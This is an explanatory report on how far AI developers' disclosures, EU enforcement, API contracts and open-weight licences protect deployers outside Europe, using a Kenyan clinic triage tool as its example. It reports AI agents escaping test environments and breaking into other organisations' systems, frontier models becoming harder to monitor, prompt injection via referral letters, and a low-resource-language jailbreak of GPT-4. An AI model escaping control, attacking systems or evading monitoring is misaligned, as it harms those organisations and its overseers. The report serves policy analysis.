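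For health, the card reports results on HealthBench, a set of conversations that OpenAI scores against criteria written by doctors. On the hardest conversations, the model earned about 46 per cent of the available points, compared with about 32 per cent for the company's earlier o3 model. An answer can lose points for omitting a useful question, so lost points do not necessarily indicate dangerous advice. OpenAI also reported that the model made far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations than its earlier models did. It said that the models do not replace a medical professional and that it does not intend them for diagnosis or treatment.

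The firm can use this information to decide which models to test. It would probably drop a model that did badly in Swahili exams, and it should ask OpenAI whether the warning about diagnosis also covers sorting patients by urgency. But the card has no figure for medical conversations in Swahili or for how often the model classifies an emergency as routine. The firm needs the second figure most, because sending a child with meningitis to the back of the queue may be fatal, whereas wrongly moving healthy people to the front wastes time.

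Much of the rest of the card concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception and attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The firm should read these pages too. If outsiders can easily manipulate a model through text in a document, for example, someone could plant instructions in a referral letter. But reading the whole card would not reduce the number of test cases the firm needs.

### How developers score on transparency

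Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They check what each company discloses about 100 items, each worth one point, from training data and computation to the model's risks and how people use it. Companies can submit their own reports for the researchers to check. If a company doesn't submit one, the researchers look for public information themselves.

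The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, whose average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall comes from changes the researchers made to the items and the group of companies.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
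| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

These scores predate California's publication duties and the AI Office's powers to enforce the EU's rules. They still show that a developer can release a model's parameters without disclosing much about how it made the model. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek all offer open-weight models but scored below Anthropic and Google, whose strongest models are closed.

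A high total also doesn't indicate medical safety, because a company gets the same credit for disclosing its energy use as for disclosing how it tested for a risk. The Nairobi firm would do better to ignore the totals and look up the few items relevant to its own questions, such as whether the developer describes known limitations.

### The AI Office starts asking

The enforcement powers that the AI Office gained on 2 August 2026 apply to any company that offers a GPAI model in the EU, wherever its headquarters, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission can:

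- request documents and information under Article 91
- evaluate a model, and require access to it, under Article 92
- order a developer to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93
- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could thus face a fine of €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving a false or misleading answer or for refusing access to a model. Before issuing an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can then make them binding.

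The AI Office has far fewer people than the companies it supervises. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team this small can test only a few models itself and will have to rely on developers' Model Reports for most of them, which makes the reports more important.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who represents GPAI developers, describes supervision before the requests as very cooperative.

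Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some had never published the summary of training content that Article 53 requires. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine.

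Virkkunen did not name the companies. The requests went mainly to those that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, so receiving one did not indicate that the Commission suspected a company of wrongdoing.

The tone changed after several incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' systems. Cornelißen reported that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said the EU could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Commission had found the two companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient.

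The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) recounts that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This last question could matter to every customer, because if a developer can no longer tell what its model is doing, its promises to watch for misuse are less reliable in Kenya as well as in Europe.

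By 6 December the Commission had not fined OpenAI or Anthropic or opened formal proceedings against them. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their replies. Proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Models that escape before release

The Commission may have a legal problem because the incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

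The Commission can reply that Article 55 mentions risks from the "development" of a model, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can answer that Article 55 applies only to GPAI models, and that an unreleased research model does not meet the definition. The exclusion would be hard to invoke if the model that escaped was already on sale in the EU.

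The answer matters to deploying countries, even though they have no part in the case, because a model under test can attack a server in Nairobi as easily as one in Paris. If the exclusion covers such tests, the strictest law on frontier models will apply only after some of the most dangerous work is over.

For now, foreign deployers can read almost nothing that enforcement produces, because the companies' replies are confidential, like their Model Reports. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. If the AI Office did this and published even a short list of the claims it had confirmed, a clinic in any country could use the list.

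### Does European protection reach other countries?

Foreign deployers who cannot see the documents might still benefit if the EU's rules make the models themselves safer. Christoph (2026) doubts this will happen on a large scale, because only the paperwork has to differ between markets. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, European data protection law had worldwide effects because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, and running a weaker version elsewhere then saved no money. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models if the EU specifies early enough what developers must change in the model itself.

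Six months earlier, Iradukunda (2025) argued that the Code's safety measures already work at that level, which would make the European version the global baseline for signatories.

Earlier research reaches different conclusions about the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules through the market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected it to be particularly likely among large American companies with high-risk AI systems. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, found that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which different authorities pursue broad common goals, try out their own rules and learn from one another. California's law fits that description quite well because it shares the idea of a safety framework with the EU's Code but has its own thresholds and definitions.

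Safety frameworks are hard to divide by jurisdiction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. The framework draws mainly on the Code and also on SB 53, so one document can serve both laws. A developer has good reason to use a single document, because if it described its safeguards differently in Brussels and Sacramento, one description might be false, and both authorities can penalise false statements. Model Reports are easier to keep separate from public documents, but the separation is between officials and everyone else, in Europe as well as in Africa.

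The Code's examples of safety measures include removing dangerous material from the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. Both change the model itself, so they apply wherever it is used, at least until somebody retrains it. The Code also mentions filtering inputs and outputs, and releasing a model to a few users first. A developer can set these separately for each country or customer. Iradukunda's argument is therefore strong for the first two measures and much weaker for the other two.

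Developers still have a reason to keep some filters on everywhere. Someone planning a cyberattack on a German hospital could open an account in Kenya, so a filter against cyberattacks that worked only in Europe would not protect Europe. This reasoning doesn't extend to local harms. A developer could filter out bad medical advice in German but not in Swahili, which would leave Swahili speakers unprotected without endangering Europeans.

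Even when a safeguard applies in other countries, it may work less well there. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to GPT-4. By trying several of these languages in turn, they got past its safeguards for 79 per cent of the requests, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. GPT-4 is now an old model and developers have since worked on this weakness, but the same model clearly gave weaker protection in countries where these languages are used.

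Companies can also respond to European rules by keeping a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta refused to license the versions of Llama 3.2 that process images to people and companies based in the EU, though a firm in Nairobi could download them. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation. When a company does this, the EU's requirements do not improve the model, and the rest of the world gets it as the developer chose to build it.

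An order under Article 93 could have a similar result. If the Commission restricted a model or had it withdrawn from the EU market, the developer could keep selling it in Kenya. The Kenyan clinics would benefit if the developer fixed the model for everyone. If the developer left Europe instead, the clinics would still be using a model that the EU considered too dangerous, although they would have heard about the EU's decision.

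The Nairobi firm can check part of this itself. If the developer's terms allow it, the firm could write 500 requests that a safe model should refuse, then send all of them from an account in Frankfurt and again from an account in Nairobi. If the model refused 98 per cent in Frankfurt and 95 per cent in Nairobi, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Repeating the test in Swahili would show how much of the protection depends on the language.

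## What API contracts promise, and what public buyers can add

A firm that uses a closed model through an API has a contract with the developer or the host, wherever the firm is based. A foreign developer has direct obligations to the Nairobi firm only through this contract. But the firm will normally accept standard terms with a click. These include useful promises about data and a few about notice, while the customer is responsible for checking whether the model's answers are good enough for its purpose.

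### The standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood on 23 November 2026, cover its API. OpenAI's customers accept a Services Agreement. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, a version dated 1 January 2026 has replaced the one from May 2025, but the clauses ConductAtlas quotes on refunds, damages and the right to leave match the older text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2025) has API terms from January 2025. A stricter set, DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), took effect on 29 April 2026, so a customer should check which set it is accepting.

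| Clause | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 | DeepSeek, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Only those on its list, which it may change | Only those on its list | No promise that the service will stay available in a given country |
| Promise about quality | The service matches its documentation in all material respects | None | None |
| Most the developer pays | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees used up in the past 12 months |
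| Lawsuits the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Lawsuits the customer covers | Those about its application, its content or its breach of the terms | Those about its inputs or its breach of the usage rules | Those arising from its breach, illegal acts or gross negligence |
| Grounds for suspension | Legal duty, breach, security emergency | Also a material rise in costs, or a supplier cutting Anthropic off | DeepSeek's own judgement that a breach or threat exists, without prior notice |
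| Notice of new terms | 30 days if the change is material | 30 days | 7 days |
| Law and forum for a Kenyan customer | California law, arbitration in San Francisco or remotely | California law, arbitration in San Francisco | Chinese law, a court in Hangzhou |

All three developers pass the main safety duty to the customer. OpenAI's agreement makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether the output is accurate and appropriate for the customer's use. Anthropic's customers must also decide where a human should review the output, and must warn their own users to check factual claims. DeepSeek describes its model as a neutral component whose purpose the customer chooses, and therefore makes the customer responsible for the finished system.

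This is reasonable because the firm knows its clinics and the developer doesn't. But none of these terms require the developer to disclose known failures or test results, which the firm needs to judge the output.

The promises about data are firmer. Anthropic may not train models on what its customers send or receive. OpenAI may do so only if the customer explicitly agrees. It also deletes the customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, unless the law requires it to keep the data or the content broke its rules. These clauses partly answer the firm's question about who keeps the patients' words.

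OpenAI's warranty could also help customers, because it defines documentation as whatever OpenAI gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". A customer could argue that this includes a system card, so that a model far worse in Swahili than its card indicated would breach the contract. OpenAI would probably answer that "documentation" means technical instructions for using the service, and that the agreement elsewhere rules out any guarantee of accuracy. DeepSeek's customers could not make the same argument, because DeepSeek expressly disclaims any promise that the service matches its description.

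None of the three sets of terms lets a customer inspect or audit a model. OpenAI's customers can ask once a year for the latest independent audit reports, which are confidential and cover security controls. Anthropic offers security certifications and audit reports through a compliance website. These documents help a clinic that is worried about stolen records, but they don't show whether the model recognises meningitis. Customers, however, must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the service.

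### Whether the terms allow triage

The Nairobi firm would have to rule out Google's Gemini API before testing anything. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, in force since 23 March 2026, forbid customers to use the service "in clinical practice" or to provide medical advice. Using a tool to tell a nurse which patient urgently needs a doctor almost certainly counts as clinical practice. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) already contained this ban, along with a ban on any use that needs approval from a medical device regulator. Google also sells its models through its cloud business under separate terms, which the firm could check before ruling out the models altogether.

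OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, repeat the GPT-5 system card's warning about diagnosis and treatment. The warning isn't a ban, since the next sentence makes customers who use the services in healthcare responsible for following the law. But if a case went badly, OpenAI could argue that a rating of "routine" amounts to a diagnosis, so the firm should get OpenAI to confirm in writing whether the terms allow triage.

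OpenAI forbids customers to send it protected health information unless they have signed its healthcare addendum. It takes its definition of that information from American privacy law, and it is debatable whether the definition covers a patient in a Kenyan public clinic. The firm could avoid the question by removing identifying details from each case or by asking OpenAI for the addendum.

DeepSeek permits a wide range of uses, but under its April 2026 terms, output is not medical advice and "shall not form the basis for further actions or omissions". Read literally, this would make any triage tool built on DeepSeek useless, because a nurse could not rely on its rating to decide whether to call the doctor or leave the patient waiting. DeepSeek presumably means it accepts no responsibility for what people do with the output.

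### Learning from a closed model's answers

The firm might want to save money by using the closed model's ratings to fine-tune its open-weight version. OpenAI forbids customers to use its output to develop models that compete with its products. It makes an exception for models that classify data, as a triage tool does when it sorts cases into three classes. But the exception ends once the customer distributes the model or sells access to it, so the firm would have to argue that its product doesn't compete with OpenAI's. Anthropic has a similar ban.

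DeepSeek's terms explicitly allow customers to train other models on its output, which gives a small firm more freedom than the American terms do. But if DeepSeek's model underrates emergencies described in Swahili, a model trained on its output may learn the same mistake, and the firm would need ratings from its own clinicians to notice.

### Notice when the model changes

The firm can rely on its test results only until the model changes. Under its agreement, OpenAI may update its services at any time. If an update "materially reduces" functionality, OpenAI notifies the customer by email, and the customer has five business days to decide whether to end the contract with 30 days' notice.

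This clause does little for safety. It protects customers against losing a feature, but an update could improve the model on average and still make it worse at recognising sick infants, possibly without OpenAI knowing. Five business days is also too short for the firm to repeat a large test. If the update causes trouble, the firm can leave, but this clause gives it no right to keep the old version.

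Anthropic's terms require 30 days' notice of new prices and new contract terms but contain no commitment about changing or retiring a model. In 2025 its developer documentation promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. A customer would find it hard to claim damages if Anthropic broke that promise, because its contract excludes any warranty not expressly stated in it. The same promise in OpenAI's documentation would arguably fall under OpenAI's warranty. DeepSeek promises to notify customers promptly of changes that may affect their rights, but it sets no notice period and treats continued use as acceptance.

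The firm can also protect itself technically. Developers often offer dated versions of a model that stay the same until they are retired, and using one lets the firm test the successor before switching. The first test takes months because the firm has to collect Swahili cases. It should keep those cases, with the clinicians' ratings, so that it can run them through later versions in hours. The host can still change a filter around a dated version, so the firm should also send a few fixed cases every day and look for changes in the answers.

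### What the liability cap leaves

Suppose the firm pays $2,000 a month for the API, or $24,000 a year. An update makes the model miss more emergencies, and four seriously ill children wait for hours before anyone notices. The firm pays their families $300,000, spends $40,000 on new tests and loses contracts that would have earned it $60,000, for a total loss of $400,000.

Under either American contract, the firm first has to show that the developer broke a promise or was legally at fault. This is difficult when the service comes "as is" and the customer has agreed to check the output. Both contracts exclude lost profits, which removes $60,000 from the claim. The developer would probably argue that the payments to the families are an indirect loss, which both contracts also exclude. Even if the firm wins every other point, the cap reduces the remaining $340,000 to $24,000, or 6 per cent of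 what the firm lost.

The cap is lowest when a product is new, which is also when people know least about its faults. If the accident happened after three months, the firm would have paid only $6,000, and OpenAI's liability would be capped at that amount. The cap also depends on the model's price rather than the number of patients, so if OpenAI halved its prices, the cap would halve too. Even the full $24,000 might not pay for a lawyer and an arbitrator in San Francisco.

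OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If OpenAI knew that an update badly damaged the model's handling of emergencies and released it without telling anyone, the firm might recover much more, but it would need OpenAI's internal documents to prove this. Anthropic makes no such exception and also applies its cap to negligence and product liability claims.

The customer's own obligations can be far larger than the cap. OpenAI's agreement requires the customer to defend OpenAI against lawsuits related to the customer's application and pay any damages, and the cap does not apply to this duty. If the four families also sued OpenAI and the case cost it $250,000, the firm could owe all of that while recovering at most $24,000 for its own loss. Anthropic's version is narrower, covering claims about the customer's inputs or the customer's violation of certain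 rules. Still, a lawyer could argue that a case about a misread description of symptoms relates to the inputs. DeepSeek caps only its own liability, so the customer's liability for direct losses is uncapped.

The families never signed the contract, so its terms, including the liability cap, don't limit their claim against the clinic, the firm or the developer. But they would find it much easier to sue the firm in Nairobi than the developer in California, so the firm will probably have to pay. It should buy insurance before its first clinic starts using the tool.

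### Buying through a cloud company

The Nairobi firm might buy access through a cloud company because it already stores its data there or can pay more conveniently. It then deals with two companies, and how they divide responsibility depends on the contracts.

Customers who used Claude through Google's cloud in 2024 also accepted terms from Anthropic (2024) that limited use to the countries Anthropic supported. The September 2024 terms for Amazon's Bedrock service were also an agreement between the customer and Anthropic (2024). Customers who used Claude through a cloud company therefore still had to follow the developer's rules, and either company could stop the service.

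When the assistant fails, the cloud company and the developer may each have a reason to blame the other. The cloud company can show that its computers answered every request on time, and the developer can ask whether the cloud company changed a setting. Before signing, the firm should find out who announces new model versions, who can read the requests, and whose liability cap applies to which fault.

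OpenAI lets customers pay through a reseller, but its agreement caps its liability at the amount the customer "paid to OpenAI". Read literally, this wording sets a cap of zero for a customer that paid only the reseller. An arbitrator might well reject that reading, but adding "or to its reseller" to the contract would remove the ambiguity.

A cloud catalogue can also contain models that aren't ready for production. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* generally limit preview products to testing and evaluation, with some exceptions, including Gemini 3 Flash on its enterprise platform. A firm that put its clinic tool into service on a preview model without an exception would break its contract.

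### When the law overrides the contract

California and China both refuse to enforce some limits on liability. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents a party from using a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In April 2025 the state's Supreme Court confirmed, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*, that the section also invalidates caps on damages for wilful injury. Article 506 of China's Civil Code voids clauses that exclude liability for physically injuring the other party, or for damaging its property intentionally or through gross negligence. Neither rule helps the Nairobi firm much with an ordinary mistake, because the injured children are not "the other party" to its contract with DeepSeek and a careless update is usually not wilful.

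The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Courts can also order the defendant to disclose evidence. Under Article 15, no contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person.

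The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, so a patient in Malta harmed by a defect in the model might be able to sue both the Nairobi firm and the model's developer. It is unclear how courts will decide when a general-purpose model is "defective". A developer will argue that occasional errors are normal and that it warned against medical use. The patient can reply that people are entitled to expect basic safety from software that the developer knows hospitals buy.

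Under the Directive, natural persons can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to property and data. The Nairobi firm cannot use it to recover the cost of lost contracts or new tests. A firm that has paid a patient can seek a contribution from others who are liable, but national law will determine whether a cap in its contract with the developer limits that contribution.

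People from outside the EU can benefit from the Directive if the product reached them in the EU. A Kenyan visitor injured by a triage tool in Malta has the same claim as a Maltese patient, but a child in Mombasa does not, because the firm supplied that product in Kenya and even a European court would normally apply Kenyan law to the injury. Customers outside Europe also contract with Anthropic's or OpenAI's American companies, while most European customers contract with the Irish subsidiaries. Kenyan patients could gain indirectly if a lawsuit in Europe forced a developer to fix its model or made internal test results public. For the firm, the Directive mainly adds to the cost of selling in Malta.

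### What the US government changed in OpenAI's contract

Large public buyers can get better terms. The General Services Administration, the American government's purchasing agency, approved a federal version of the OpenAI agreement on 30 April 2026. It covers the same kind of service and keeps much of the standard text, but several of the changes would help a clinic:

- The cap does not apply to death or personal injury caused by OpenAI's negligence.
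- The government does not have to cover OpenAI's costs when others sue it.
- OpenAI may not materially reduce the services without the consent of an authorised official.
- If OpenAI discontinues a service, the government gets back the unused part of its fees.
- During a dispute, OpenAI has to keep providing the service until the dispute is resolved.

In the Nairobi example, the first change could let the firm claim most of what it pays the families, instead of at most $24,000, if it could prove negligence. The third change is stronger than any of the standard terms on model changes, but the parties could still disagree about whether a model that has become worse at one task counts as a reduced service.

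Even the American government did not obtain a warranty of accuracy, and it remains solely responsible for evaluating the output. An addendum for OpenAI's government-certified environment also requires agencies to moderate content, tell OpenAI about notable spikes in serious abuse, and have a person review generated code before using it in production. Chat applications must keep to set topics or base their answers on trusted documents. The government's duty to cover OpenAI's costs was deleted, but the government promises instead that its applications will not lead to claims by others, so it may still bear some of that risk.

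Size explains only part of this. The addendum attributes the changes to terms that were "inconsistent with procurement laws and regulations". An official who legally cannot accept foreign arbitration or unlimited indemnities does not need to be a skilled negotiator, because the supplier must change the clause or lose the customer. Kenya's parliament could give its ministries the same protection by law. Some suppliers would refuse to sell to them, but OpenAI at least already has the wording, and parts of the addendum refer to whatever law applies to the customer.

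Public buyers below national level can also change contract terms. The California State University system's agreement with OpenAI (CSU, 2026) rejects any additional terms that the university's authorised staff have not approved in writing, so a new policy posted on a website cannot change the agreement without their approval. By contrast, the US government version of Anthropic's terms still requires customers to follow the company's usage policy and list of supported regions.

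Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy when Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026. Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, and exclude liability for the consequences. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access. A supplier cannot promise to disobey its own government, but it could agree to refunds, early warning where the law permits it, and help moving to another model.

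### Testing before and after purchase

A public buyer can also improve its position by deciding what it must know before it buys. Japan's 2026 guideline for government procurement of generative AI requires ministries to test systems using check sheets and to verify the systems again after major model updates. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to use its 2026 AI assessment framework.

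The Japanese rule on updates covers model changes, which standard API contracts handle poorly. The rule works only if somebody tells the ministry about the change. The ministry's supplier may be a Japanese software firm that rents the model from an American developer, and the firm can pass on only what the developer announces. Somebody also has to decide which updates are "major". A developer may consider a new safety filter minor even if it makes the model refuse questions about drug doses.

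On a check sheet, a supplier can answer "yes" when asked whether it has tested for errors, without saying how many it found. The ministry would learn more by asking for the number of test cases, the languages tested and the rate of each kind of error. Once several ministries ask for the same figures, a supplier has a reason to produce them in advance, and smaller buyers can ask for a copy.

A mandatory assessment in New South Wales, by contrast, binds the agency, which must consider risks even when a salesperson is pressing for a quick decision, but it places no duty on a developer in San Francisco. Schwab and colleagues found this pattern across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, where any duties fall mostly on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms. An agency can still refuse to sign a contract until the supplier provides the information the assessment needs.

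### A tender for Kenyan clinics

When it buys the triage assistant, Kenya's health ministry could require the supplier to use a dated version of the model, test it on about 450 emergencies in Swahili, and repeat the test before switching to another version. The ministry could also ask for 90 days' notice of a change, a liability cap based on the possible harm to patients, and a plan for when the model becomes unavailable.

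The Nairobi firm can carry out the tests, but it cannot honestly promise 90 days' notice if the developer promises it 30 or none. If it accepts liability of $1 million and can recover at most $24,000 from the developer, it must cover the other $976,000 itself. A cautious firm would raise its price, buy insurance or withdraw, but a reckless one would sign anyway. The ministry could therefore end up with a strict contract and a supplier that would go bankrupt after one serious accident.

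To avoid this, the ministry could contract with the developer directly for the model and with the firm for the rest of the system, but the contract would have to be large enough for the developer to negotiate. A developer that finds the ministry's procurement conditions too demanding can decline the sale and continue to serve private hospitals in Kenya on its standard terms. The ministry could also ask the firm to keep its open-weight version ready as a replacement. After a switch, no foreign company could change the model in use without the firm's knowledge, though the firm would take over most of the remaining responsibility.

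## Fine-tuned and open-weight models: where the developer's assurance ends

The developer of a closed model keeps working on its safety after the sale. It filters requests, watches for misuse, closes abusive accounts and replaces faulty versions. If the Nairobi firm downloads an open-weight model instead, it receives only a set of files and has to do all of this work itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer can monitor users, screen their requests or ban them only while it controls access to the model. Once the weights are public, the developer loses these options permanently. The model keeps the behaviour it was trained to have, such as refusing dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

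For a clinic, losing the developer's corrections probably matters more than losing its monitoring. If the developer of a closed model learns that the model confuses two drug names, it can fix the fault for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but the copy in Nairobi will go on confusing the drugs until somebody there hears of the problem and the firm repeats its fine-tuning and testing on the new version.

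Some firms rent an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. The host may add its own filters, but the developer's safety tests don't measure how well those filters work.

### What still holds after fine-tuning

Some of the developer's evidence remains valid for an exact copy and becomes unreliable once the firm trains the model further.

| Developer's evidence | Exact copy on the firm's server | After fine-tuning |
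|---|---|---|
| Architecture, size and origin of the training data | Still true | Still true, but the firm must add its own data |
| Exam scores, including in Swahili | Roughly valid with the same settings | Measure again |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Valid for the model without filters | Measure again in every language |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in documents | Test with the firm's own software | Test again |
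| Results that depend on the developer's filters or monitoring | Not valid | Not valid |
| Evidence that the model can do something dangerous | Assume it still can | Assume it still can |
| Evidence that the model cannot do something dangerous | Valid for the methods the developer tried | Measure again if it matters for the use |

The last two rows differ because further training can add an ability or bring out one that the original tests missed. Many firms also compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The compressed model is no longer an "exact copy" and may answer differently, so the firm should test the version that the clinics will use.

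### Harmless data can weaken refusals

A firm can unintentionally make a model less safe by fine-tuning it on harmless data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples (600 instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese). They repeated the training three times with different random starting points. They gave the original and fine-tuned versions 291 harmful requests in each language and counted the harmful answers and refusals using a guard, a second model that classifies answers.

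| Language | Harmful answers before | Change in points | Refusals before | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 (not statistically detectable) | 71.1% | −5.3 |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 | 59.8% | −10.3 |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 | 66.3% | −8.1 |
| Swahili | 6.2% | +0.3 (not statistically detectable) | 50.9% | −9.3 |

A team that counted harmful answers only in English would have noticed nothing. The Korean rate rose to about 18 per cent even when the researchers left Korean out of the training, so poor Korean training data can't explain the result.

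The Swahili row should worry the Nairobi firm. The original model refused only about half of the harmful requests in Swahili, and it refused fewer still after training that contained no Swahili at all. The guard found hardly any increase in harmful answers after that training. The model may have given useless or harmless replies where it had previously refused, but the guard may also have missed some of the harm. In Swahili, the guard agreed with the researchers' labels too rarely to meet their 80 per cent standard, and they had based those labels on English translations.

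Even in Korean, where the guard barely met the standard, its estimate of the change was too high. Three native speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three found that the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers more often, but they put the increase at 6 to 10 points, compared with the guard's 14 for the same training run. The guard also flagged answers to harmless questions more often when they came from the fine-tuned model. A firm can therefore use a guard to find languages that need attention, but it needs human readers to measure the size of the problem.

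Good results on the intended task don't rule out this damage. When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained the model to summarise news in one sentence, its summaries improved, but the Korean rate still rose by 4.5 points. They reduced the damage from the original training by mixing a few dozen of the model's own refusals, copied five times, into the data, but the model then also refused more harmless requests. This could be dangerous in a clinic, where a nurse who describes a child's overdose needs an answer immediately.

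Fine-tuning a model for medicine can make it less safe in medical conversations. The Japanese benchmark *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in conversations of several turns, with higher scores for safer behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 5.60, and a version that another developer had fine-tuned for medicine scored 4.50. The larger 32-billion-parameter model had the same problem, with its score falling from 6.40 to 4.85 after fine-tuning.

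*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) likewise found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. The UltraMedical models became consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. Fine-tuning can apparently preserve safety if the developer designs it to. But both benchmarks mainly test how models handle harmful requests, so neither shows whether a fine-tuned model sorts patients correctly.

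Results can also differ between training runs. In the Tiny Aya experiment, the three runs produced Korean rates of 19.2, 15.5 and 18.9 per cent. Because of such variation, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends several rounds of fine-tuning and testing, while acknowledging that this takes more computation. That is the right standard for research on a training method, but the Nairobi firm will put only one trained version into the clinics. It can concentrate on testing that version thoroughly, though it can't reuse the results for the next one.

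### What the licences disclaim

Moonshot AI charges nothing for its open-weight model Kimi K3 and lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and sell it. In return, the user accepts the model and its output "as is", with no warranty of any kind, including fitness for a particular purpose. The licence also excludes liability for every kind of claim. In the earlier example, a faulty update cost the Nairobi firm $400,000, and the API contracts limited its recovery to $24,000. Under this licence it would recover nothing, unless a court set the exclusion aside.

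The licence also doesn't commit the developer to documenting known failures, warning users about new ones or publishing corrections. Free software normally comes without such commitments, because its developers could hardly give it away if they had to cover every user's losses, but hospitals rarely use it to decide which patients see a doctor.

The conditions that developers have recently added protect their income. If a company sells access to language models, and it and its affiliates have revenues above $20 million over any 12 months, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Building the model into a specific feature of a product, such as a triage assistant, does not count as selling access.

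Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) describes similar changes at other Chinese developers. Alibaba restricts large commercial users of Qwen3.8-Max but offers the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under the standard Apache 2.0 licence. MiniMax banned commercial use of its M2.7 model, then allowed it for M3 with a revenue threshold of $20 million. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash remain under the permissive MIT licence. The Apache and MIT licences also disclaim warranties and liability, so the firm gets no more protection by choosing a model with different commercial conditions.

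### The AI Act's exemption for open-source models

Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation for authorities and from giving documentation to firms that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must allow everyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

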